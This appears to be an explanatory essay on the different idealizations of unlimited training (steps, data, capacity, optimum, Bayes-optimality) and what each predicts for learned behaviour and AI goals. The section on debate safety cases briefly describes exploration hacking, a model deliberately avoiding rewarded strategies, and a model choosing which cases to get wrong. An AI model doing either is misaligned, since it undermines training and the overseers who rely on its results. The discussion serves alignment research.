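# What "training to the limit" means: the different idealizations of unlimited training and what each predicts

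## What it means to reason about a trained system from a limit

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often ask what this process would produce "in the limit", for example if training never stopped or the data were endless. They find limits attractive because they are simpler than real training runs. Nobody can predict in detail what a particular network will learn from a month of training, but researchers can sometimes prove mathematically what it would learn if some resource were unlimited.

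"Training to the limit" is used for at least five different assumptions: unlimited training steps, unlimited data, unlimited model capacity, a perfect search for the best solution, and ideal reasoning from a stated starting belief, known as Bayes-optimal behaviour. These do not all lead to the same system, so an argument about what future AI systems will want can be sound under one assumption and fail under another.

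### Training and its three sources of error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples, each an input paired with the right output, and a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The training program runs the network on some examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly in those directions, and repeats. One step of this procedure, called gradient descent, replaces the parameters w with w − η∇L̂(w), where L̂ is the average loss on the examples, ∇L̂ is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, developers make today's large models by repeating a simple update of this kind millions of times.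 The networks have billions of parameters, and the training data contain trillions of tokens (fragments of words).

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with an environment. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an environment consists of states, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a reward for each step. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. Training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward in the environment.

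A distribution describes how often each situation arises. The training distribution describes training and the deployment distribution describes use, and the two may differ. The support of a distribution is the set of situations with a probability above zero. A developer wants a low population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution, but can measure only the empirical loss, which is the average over the examples in hand.

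Statisticians had long split the resulting shortfall into two parts when, in 2007, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a term for imperfect optimization. The split compares four functions. Let f₀ be the best function of any kind, f₁ the best one that the network can represent, f₂ the one among those that does best on the examples in hand, and f₃ the one that training actually returns. Writing L for the population loss:

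L(f₃) − L(f₀) = [L(f₁) − L(f₀)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)]

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Bottou and Bousquet average each error term over the random choice of training examples. Unlimited capacity removes approximation error, which comes from a family of functions that is too small. Unlimited data removes estimation error, which comes from judging functions on a finite sample. Perfect optimization removes the last term, optimization error.

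Suppose a program must predict which parcels will arrive late. Distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 km. Parcels going further than 500 km are late 90% of the time, and the rest are late 10% of the time. The best possible rule predicts "late" above 500 km and is wrong for 10% of parcels. Now suppose the program can only use a cut-off of 300, 600 or 900 km. The best of these, 600, is wrong for 18% of parcels, so the approximation error is 8 percentage points. In a small, unlucky sample, 300 looks best, but it is wrong for 26% of all parcels, which adds an estimation error of 8 points. The search for the best cut-off on that sample starts at 900, stops early and returns 900, which is wrong for 42%, so the optimization error is 16 points. Together, the three errors put the program 32 points above the best possible error rate.

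If the same search had stopped at 600, the optimization error would have been minus 8 points, because bad optimization would have offset some of the error from a bad sample. Bottou and Bousquet point out that the empirical loss is an approximation, so there is little reason to minimize it very accurately. They found that, with a fixed computing budget, crude methods that use one random example per step gave the best results on new data despite being the worst optimizers.

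Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the split to argue against what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training returns a function with the lowest possible population loss. The assumption would hold, they write, given unrestricted capacity, a training distribution identical to the real one, and enough computing power to find the global minimum. No real project has any of these, so they conclude that trained models almost surely fail to satisfy their objective. They go too far in stating that all three terms are at least zero and that any non-zero term refutes the assumption, because the optimization term can be negative and can cancel another. (If 500 km were added to the permitted cut-offs and the search happened to stop there, the program would be perfect with two non-zero terms.) Their conclusion still holds, since nobody should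 count on such luck, but it is fairly weak, because a model that errs once in a billion cases also fails the assumption. For an argument from a limit, the existence of small errors matters much less than where the errors fall.

### What the three terms leave out

Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that each of the best functions in their formula is unique, which is rarely true for large networks. If some class of parcels is late exactly half the time, a rule that always predicts "late" for that class has the same loss as one that never does, and no amount of data or optimization will distinguish them. Two policies may likewise reach the same total reward through different behavior.

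The more common source of ties is inputs outside the support. No parcel in the example travels more than 1,000 km. Suppose one rule predicts "late" for everything above 500 km, while another predicts "late" between 500 and 1,000 km and "on time" beyond that. The two rules have identical population loss but disagree about every parcel sent overseas. According to UK AISI's agenda, a training set fixes behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and infinitely many functions match it there while diverging elsewhere. The function a developer gets depends on inductive bias, the combined tendency of the architecture, the optimizer and the rest of the set-up to produce some solutions rather than others. It can even vary between runs. According to the same agenda, networks with identical architectures can end up in qualitatively different solutions, some memorizing their data and others generalizing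 from it. Maier and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails on insects against unusual backgrounds.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the formula assumes examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but an agent's choices affect which examples it sees. For example, suppose a depot's policy chooses between two couriers and receives a reward of 1 for each punctual delivery. Courier A is on time 70% of the time and courier B 90%. B is late on its first few trips, so the policy shifts to A and never tries B again. After a million more deliveries, the estimate of A's punctuality is excellent, but there is no new information about B's. The policy is still far from optimal, and more training steps will not help unless something makes it explore by trying actions it does not currently favour.

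### Five idealizations

Each of the five assumptions makes one resource unlimited, or one part of the process perfect, and holds other things fixed.

| Idealization | Held fixed | Goes to infinity, or becomes perfect | What is then guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited training steps | The examples or the environment, the network, the update rule | The number of updates | For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and suitable step sizes, the lowest empirical loss within the network's reach. For neural networks in general, no such promise. In an environment, nothing about actions that training has stopped trying |
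| Unlimited data | The distribution behind the examples, the family of functions | The number of independent examples | For a family of limited size, empirical loss matches population loss, so estimation error goes to zero. This holds for that distribution only |
| Unlimited capacity | The distribution, and usually the examples | The size of the family | Some function in the family comes as close as desired to the best possible one, so approximation error goes to zero. Training may still miss it |
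| Global optimum | The objective, the examples or the environment, the family | The search | No member of the family has a lower loss on those examples, or a higher expected reward in that environment. Ties remain |
| Bayes-optimal behaviour | A prior (a starting assignment of probabilities to hypotheses), a loss or reward, the evidence so far | The reasoning | No other way of predicting or acting does better in expectation under that prior. In the actual world another might |

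The table's rows do not correspond one-to-one with the three error terms. Unlimited steps and a global optimum both concern the optimization term, but the first describes a process and the second assumes that the process succeeds. The definition of Bayes-optimal behaviour does not mention training. The word "Bayes" also has two meanings here. Maier and colleagues, following common usage in statistics, use "Bayes" optimum for f₀, which is best under the true distribution. A Bayes-optimal agent in the table's sense is best under its prior, which may be badly wrong.

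The order in which the limits are taken also matters. For families that are linear in their d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet give an upper bound on estimation error proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows with d fixed, but increases without limit as d grows with n fixed. A growing bound does not prove that the error grows, but the guarantee in the second row of the table is lost if capacity goes to infinity first.

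### The limit as a relaxed problem

People reason from limits for two different purposes, which are often confused. One is to find out which problems are hard. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2020) compares this to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. A driver with a petrol car doesn't start with the filling stations, because they are everywhere, but a driver with an electric car might plan the whole route around charging points. In AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, Wentworth treats computing power and data like the filling stations because both are growing quickly. With enough of both, the best possible prediction is available in principle, through Bayesian updating on models of low-level physics or approximations of Solomonoff induction (an idealized,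 uncomputable method that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data, favouring short ones). He doesn't expect anyone to build such a system, but he assumes this prediction is available and asks what still goes wrong, treating the failures that remain as candidates for the hard part of alignment.

In a comment on the post, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, named Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the methodology of unbounded analysis as the standard reference for this way of working. The version in *Unbounded analysis* uses computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. No physical computer could run it, and it took another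 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Still, Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess program has to do. The essay argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less.

The essay describes several ways this method can fail. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes take longer to find. An author may also assume away the confusing part of the problem. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to build a successor with the same goals. If the agent can simulate its successor exactly, the problem disappears, but only because the agent is then bigger than the successor, and the original question was how it could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. Or the author may hide the difficulty in a symbol in the formula that nobody knows how to compute. According to the essay, a paper that was suspiciously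 easy to write is a warning sign of these last two failures.

John Maxwell raised a sharper objection in the comments on the 2020 post, that some failures appear only in the hypothetical limit and not in existing algorithms. His example was the malign universal prior, the conjecture that some of the programs Solomonoff induction weighs would contain agents that shape its predictions for their own ends. He asked whether such a failure is the inevitable result of scaling up any algorithm or a quirk of the particular unbounded algorithm under discussion.

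johnswentworth granted the point and answered that trouble in one unbounded algorithm does not show that the problem is hard. His method is problem relaxation: drop a constraint, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the original. Every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder. Unlimited resources are a permission, with no obligation to use them. If avoiding Solomonoff induction makes the malign prior go away, then the malign prior was an easy problem. Only a difficulty that nobody knows how to avoid, even with infinite data and computing power, is a good candidate for a hard one.

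The reply works, but it means that exhibiting a disaster in some idealized agent proves little until someone has looked for other designs and found none. Even then, "nobody knows a way" reflects who has searched as much as the problem itself. The inference also runs in only one direction. If a problem remains with unlimited resources, a lack of resources was not the cause, but a problem that disappears with them may still take 47 years to solve in practice. Donald Hobson, another commenter, offered a rationale that avoids some of this. He would assume infinite computing power less to reveal the hard parts than to show which parts one can solve without the rest. In his view, good finite algorithms tend towards some tidy infinite behaviour, and the infinite version is often easier to find.

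### The limit as a forecast

The other purpose is to predict what training will produce, as in the claim that a system trained long enough will maximize its reward. Alex Turner rejects such convergence arguments about reward. Evan Hubinger's definition of outer alignment also refers to models that are optimal in the limit.

In relaxation, it is safe to assume an absurd amount of computing power because the aim is to find hard problems, and if that much power doesn't help, less won't. But a forecast based on the same assumption can be wrong. Someone in 1950 who took Shannon's exhaustive search as a prediction would have expected chess programs to make no mistakes. The more practical programs that Shannon went on to consider search a smaller tree and judge positions by such things as the balance of pieces. These shortcuts cause their mistakes, and the perfect player gives no information about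 the shortcuts.

A forecast has to use the limit that the actual training process is approaching. If training repeatedly goes over a fixed set of examples, it approaches, at best, the lowest empirical loss on those examples, regardless of the population optimum. If the depot's policy has stopped calling courier B, more deliveries move it towards "always A", even though the optimal policy is "always B". The forecaster also needs some reason to think that a system near the limit behaves like one at the limit in the respect that matters. A policy that matches the optimal one in all but a thousandth of cases is very close to it by the usual measures, but it could still do serious damage if that thousandth contains every case where serious damage is possible.

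In 2025 several researchers proposed dividing the work between theory and experiment. The post *The Sweet Lesson* reports a talk in which Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, said that theorists should work out the limiting properties of safety methods, assuming sufficient computing power and data. Experimenters should then check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice, such as whether learning has converged and whether the simplifying assumptions are reasonable. The post adds that the choice of limits has changed. Earlier theorists listed the properties an ideal reasoner ought to have and looked for something that satisfied them. Now that the likely ingredients of powerful AI are roughly known, theorists can ask what existing training methods would produce in the limit. The institute's alignment team formally adopted this approach in its May 2025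 research agenda, which defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process meets some specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The agenda pairs this proof with evidence that the process will in fact converge.

The most fully worked example is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human's judgment of the exchange. The method is meant to make honesty the winning strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on this. A theorem about the game applies to its global equilibrium, where neither debater could do better with a different policy. To apply the theorem to a real system, the developer must show that the game has an equilibrium that systems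 of realistic size can play, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is approximately the global one.

Their evidence gets weaker with each condition. For existence, they ask for a mathematical proof. For convergence, a developer could observe that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. For the step from local to global, they have a result that such equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not that small. They also have what they admit is a hunch that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them. This is like courier B, except that the agent stays away on purpose. Diminishing returns look the same in both cases. They suggest freezing one debater and continuing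 to train the other. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back good moves. But they say they do not know how to get robust guarantees about exploration, and they call this a major gap.

Even if the argument succeeds, the theory only guarantees correct answers in all but a fraction ε of cases. Learning theory treats those cases as random draws from the distribution, but UK AISI point out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose which cases to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is the worst possible one, restrict the argument to settings where a few such errors do little harm, and keep training the system while it is in use so that the deployment distribution cannot drift from the one the guarantee covers.

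Irving has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence, and in 2026 he discussed the state of this programme with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He still wants theory for the cases that nobody can yet test, based on a mathematical model of a system with superhuman abilities in which one could try to prove that a method of oversight works. At present, he said, "you absolutely cannot do that" for any of the methods in use. Experiments are limited too, because current models lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. A test of debate on today's systems is therefore far from the limit that the theorems describe.

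## Unlimited training steps on a fixed dataset

Suppose a developer collects a fixed set of examples and runs gradient descent on it forever. Even if training reaches the lowest possible empirical loss, that may determine very little about the model beyond its answers on those examples, as a model with only two weights shows.

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, giving w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is x = (1, 1) with the right answer y = 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its slope is the same for both weights, so every step adds the same amount to each, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (1, −1), where the difference is 2, ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both end points have zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0) the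 first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

A trillion more steps would change neither answer, because the slope is zero at both end points. Unlimited steps determine the model's output only on the training input and, for this simple model, its multiples, such as (2, 2). The output on other inputs depends on inductive bias, which here comes from the starting point and the update rule. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that gradient descent from the origin on a least-squares problem with many perfect fits finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which here is (0.5, 0.5). This bias helps if the true rule is to average the two inputs, but if the true rule is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, the model that started at the origin stays wrong on those other inputs however long it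 trains.

### Maximum-margin convergence

The starting point matters less if the model predicts a category instead of a number. Suppose the model outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and the correct output for (1, 1) is "yes". The usual loss for such problems, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂)) here. It keeps falling as w₁ + w₂ grows but never reaches zero, so training increases the sum without limit. The difference between the weights still never changes, but it becomes small relative to their sum.

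If the weights start at (−3, 3) and the step size is 0.1, the model classifies the training example correctly after one step, but it answers "no" to the new input (1, 0) because w₁ is negative. After about 2,000 steps, w₁ passes zero and the model answers "yes". The same change takes about 110,000 steps from (−5, 5) and more than two billion from (−10, 10). Training accuracy is 100% throughout.

Soudry and colleagues proved the general version, for any data that a linear boundary through the origin can separate and for losses with this kind of exponential tail. After t steps the weights are roughly ŵ log t, plus a remainder that grows far more slowly or not at all. Their direction therefore converges to that of ŵ from any starting point. ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It wins because an example's pull on the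 weights shrinks exponentially as the model classifies it more confidently, so late in training only the examples nearest the boundary still have any effect. (The starting point still decides inputs that lie exactly on the limiting boundary, such as (1, −1) in the example.)

The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand and the distance by half. Halving the distance again takes a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues offer this slow convergence as one reason why a classifier can keep improving long after its training error reaches zero. They also stress that the bias is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different one.

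Converging to a wide margin is often desirable. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey, large-margin solutions come with guarantees about performance on new data. These guarantees cover only data from the same distribution as the training data.

### Drift after zero loss

Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it estimates the slope of the loss from a few random examples at each step. In a large network, the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly typically form a continuous surface. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, worked out how SGD moves once it reaches this surface.

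With a small step size η, SGD approaches the surface in about 1/η steps. After that, noise keeps pushing the weights slightly off the surface and the gradient pulls them back. Because the shape of the loss varies, these effects do not quite cancel, and the weights drift steadily along the surface by about η² per step. They therefore need about 1/η² steps to travel a noticeable distance. With η = 0.001, and again ignoring constants, SGD takes a thousand steps to reach the surface and a million to move noticeably along it. When the noise comes from random errors in the labels, the weights drift towards flatter regions, where small changes to them affect the loss less.

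This drift can determine whether the model finds the right rule. Li and colleagues consider a problem with d inputs, of which only κ matter. When training starts from large weights, SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples, whereas gradient descent without noise needs on the order of d. If ten of a million inputs matter, that is roughly 140 examples compared with a million, up to constant factors.

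The theorem concerns vanishingly small step sizes, and the drift continues only while there is noise. If the labels are clean and the model fits every example exactly, each example's squared error has a slope of zero, so the noise disappears and the drift stops. The two-weight regression model would not drift either, because its loss is equally flat at every perfect fit.

### Grokking

Networks trained on arithmetic have also shown delayed changes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97). The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on this half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalization until step 100,000 and reached nearly perfect accuracy only around step one million. They called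 this late improvement grokking.

Delayed generalization does not always happen. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized their examples within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. When the dataset was well above the minimum size needed for generalization, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose more or less together.

Much of the later work explains the delay by weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. Suppose the two-weight regression model from earlier starts at (1, −1), with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001. After 35 steps, its output on the training example is within 0.001 of the correct value. Fitting the training example doesn't change the difference w₁ − w₂. Only weight decay does,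 multiplying it by 1 − ηλ = 0.9999 at each step, so the difference takes about 7,000 steps to halve. The model's output for (1, 0) is therefore still about 1.5 at step 35. It falls to 1.0 around step 7,000 and to 0.51 by step 50,000.

This model groks if the true rule is "average the two inputs", but if the true rule is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, it slowly goes from nearly correct to wrong while its training error barely changes.

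Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that the same thing happens in linear regression with many more weights than examples. The part of the weights that the data do not affect shrinks as (1 − ηλ)^t, so the delay grows in proportion to 1/λ and can be made arbitrarily long. When λ is small, training ends close to the perfect fit with the smallest norm. They describe the change in Bayesian terms as a move from a misspecified prior to a well-specified one. At λ = 0, the two-weight model's output stays at 1.5 forever, but with any positive λ it eventually moves away from 1.5, and for small λ it ends near 0.5.

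Other work from 2026 reports similar time scales in nonlinear networks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes an 84-by-90 grid of networks trained with different learning rates and decay strengths, in which the time to generalize scaled inversely with the product of the two. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), ten runs at each strength gave the following pattern:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Steps to grok |
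|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | about 12,700 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | about 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | about 43,700 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

At the top of the range, weight decay is strong enough to interfere with fitting the examples. The failures at the bottom are harder to interpret because those runs may have ended too early. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, grokking at λ = 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps.

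Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which delayed generalization occurs without it. But generalization reached this way may not last. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports runs of up to ten million steps on fixed data without weight decay, in which test accuracy rose late and then collapsed. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a repeat with a small amount of weight decay, in which test accuracy stayed near its peak for a long time. A researcher would draw a different conclusion about the limit of training without weight decay depending on whether they stopped after memorization, after grokking or after the collapse.

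It is unclear how much of this carries over to large systems. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly non-standard setup. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that in typical large-scale training, test performance closely follows training performance.

### The transience of in-context learning

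More training can also replace a general strategy with a narrower one. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that a transformer could solve either by in-context learning or from memory. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels instead.

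To see which strategy a model used, Singh and colleagues tested it on inputs with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying from the input works. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling, as the model gradually shifted to memorization. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, when in-context learning still looked permanent.

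They suspect that the copying strategy fades, even though it already solves the task, because copying is slightly imprecise. Attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier inputs, always gives some weight to the wrong ones. The training loss was cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to many categories and likewise never reaches zero, so a tiny advantage for memorized labels could keep influencing the weights indefinitely. If this is right, the two strategies never had exactly the same loss, even though both could get the training answers right. Anyone who argues that a limit leaves two behaviours tied therefore has to compare their losses as well as their accuracy.

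Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. An L2 penalty, which like weight decay favours small weights, seemed to stop the decline for as long as they trained, but models trained with it memorized little or nothing. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that the surviving strategy is a hybrid that uses both the memorized labels and the context. The hybrid eventually replaces in-context learning but also helps it to appear. The two share some internal machinery, and in the study's set-up in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the hybrid. All these experiments used small models and artificial tasks. The 2023 paper suggests that the many rare words in natural language may delay the effect, which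 could be why nobody had documented it in large language models.

### When repeating text starts to hurt

For language models, the cost of repetition is now a practical question, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, published a formula for the effect of repeated passes. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the same text, and measured the loss on text held out from training:

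loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and the next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by too little training. The last term is a penalty for overfitting. With standard weight decay (λ = 0.1), δ is about 1.7, so each extra pass increases the overfitting penalty more than the one before, while the benefit of further training shrinks.

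Another pass raises the predicted loss once the penalty it adds exceeds its benefit. With the fitted constants, the formula puts this turning point at about 8 passes for a model of 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens, and at about 5 for a model twice that size. Using ten times the usual weight decay (λ = 1.0) moves the turning points to about 13 and 8 passes. With standard weight decay, the smaller model's predicted loss after 16 passes is about 0.2 above its minimum, but still far below its loss after one pass.

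In a simpler version of Lovelace and colleagues' formula, strong weight decay cuts the penalty coefficient by about 70%, but it gives a higher loss when the model sees the text only once. They connect this result to earlier work by Konwoo Kim and colleagues, who assumed unlimited computing power and fixed data and found that the best weight decay can be ten times the standard amount. Lovelace and colleagues' formula also implies that, past a certain amount of computing power, developers should use any extra to train a larger model with fewer passes. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a formula that treats repeated text as new gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while theirs gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. When they trained both, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 20.4 for the smaller model and 17.7 for the larger.

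This formula should not be extrapolated to infinitely many passes. It covers at most 16 passes in their experiments, and they warn that it does not capture double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again. It does suggest that a developer who wants low loss on new text has good reason to stop after a modest number of passes. The limit of endless repetition is a poor forecast for such a developer, because training stops long before that limit.

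### What this limit predicts about motivations

Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model to imitate 10,000 recorded replies. In every case, the reply that solved the customer's problem also earned the highest rating. A model that chooses replies because they solve problems and a model that chooses them because it expects high ratings could produce the same output in all 10,000 cases. Their loss would then be the same, as it was for (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). The two models would differ when a customer is likely to give the highest rating to a flattering reply that solves nothing, but the data contains no such case.

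If training does reach the lowest possible loss, this limit predicts that the model will score perfectly on the 10,000 training cases. "Perfect" means the best score the data allow, since no model can match two different recorded replies to the same message every time. Weight decay also moves the end point very slightly away from the best fit. The model could have any goal that would not have led it to give a worse reply in any of these cases, even a goal that has nothing to do with customers, provided it has some other reason to give good replies. It need not have a goal at all, because a large enough lookup table would score just as well.

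Inductive bias might still favour one of these possibilities, but the known results describe that bias in terms of small norms, wide margins and flat regions of the loss. Nobody has shown which of these properties, if any, distinguishes a model whose goal is to help from one whose goal is to get high ratings. An argument that endless training favours a particular goal therefore needs a further premise about the optimizer and the regularization, and must specify how long training lasts. The experiments on in-context learning did not involve goals, but they give some reason to doubt that a disposition observed partway through training will remain at the end. The models in those experiments changed strategy while their training loss steadily improved, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no warning.

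## Unlimited training steps in a fixed environment

In reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed dataset, an agent that stops trying an action also stops learning about it, as happened with courier B. The main theorems about unlimited learning from experience therefore specify which states and actions the agent must keep trying.

### Value iteration and Q-learning

In a simple example, a warehouse robot chooses one of three routes on each trip. Route A earns a reward of 1 and route B earns 2, and both return the robot to the warehouse floor. Route C earns 0 and drops the robot into a basement, where every action earns 0 forever. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, of 0.9.

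Always taking route B is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 20. The optimal action value, Q*, is the expected discounted total from taking an action once and choosing optimally afterwards. On the floor, Q* is 20 for B, 19 for A (1 + 0.9 × 20) and 0 for C.

If the developer knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, value iteration can calculate all this without any exploration. It starts with a guess V for the value of each state and repeatedly applies

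V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where R is the expected reward, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Starting from 0, the guesses for the floor are 2, 3.8, 5.42 and so on towards 20, and each round cuts the remaining error by a tenth. With approximate calculations, some error may never go away. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, list a standard bound in which a worst-case error of ε in the values can leave the policy short of the optimum by ε/(1 − γ)², ignoring constants. At γ = 0.9 that is 100ε, however many rounds follow.

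Q-learning works without knowing the environment. It keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)]

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α meet two conditions. For each entry, the step sizes must sum to infinity, so that learning can overcome any starting estimate, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meets both conditions.

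Trying everything infinitely often is a strong condition, but Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. They also consider an agent that stores its experiences and reuses them. If it replays the same records forever, it finds the best actions for the sample it observed, which may not be the best for the environment. If courier B was late on all three recorded trips, endless replay leaves B's estimated punctuality at zero. Replaying the same records forever is the fixed-dataset limit again, even though the data came from an environment.

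### Exploration that fades but never stops

The Q-learning theorem concerns the agent's estimates, not its behaviour, so it holds even if the agent acts at random forever. For the behaviour to become optimal as well, the rate of exploration must fall towards zero, but the agent must never stop exploring entirely.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000; not the Singh of the in-context learning experiments) shows how to do this. In one of its schedules, the agent picks a random action with probability c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. The probability tends to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so the agent still tries every action infinitely often. If the value estimates are stored in a table and the step sizes are suitable, both the estimates and the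 behaviour converge to the optimum. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state.

Exploring at a constant rate can lead to a different policy. Singh and colleagues studied SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of what the agent does, including its exploratory mistakes. In their three-state example, one action leads towards a state where a wrong choice greatly reduces the reward. Without exploration, this action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, the values are 58.6 and 58.8, so the alternative is better. They proved that, for a common class of constant exploration rules, SARSA converges to the best policy among those that explore by the same rule. A developer who then switches exploration off may get an overly cautious policy.

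### Policy gradients and starting states

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, a table holds a number θ(s, a) for each state and action, and the policy picks a with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)), a rule called softmax. The slope of the expected reward V with respect to each number is

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s, π(a | s) is its probability of choosing action a there, and A(s, a) is how much better a is than the policy's average choice. If the agent never visits a state, d(s) is zero and training doesn't change the policy there.

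Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method converges to optimal values in every state, given exact gradients, small enough steps, and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed that the shortfall from the optimal value after t updates shrinks as 1/t. The constant in this rate can be large enough to make convergence very slow.

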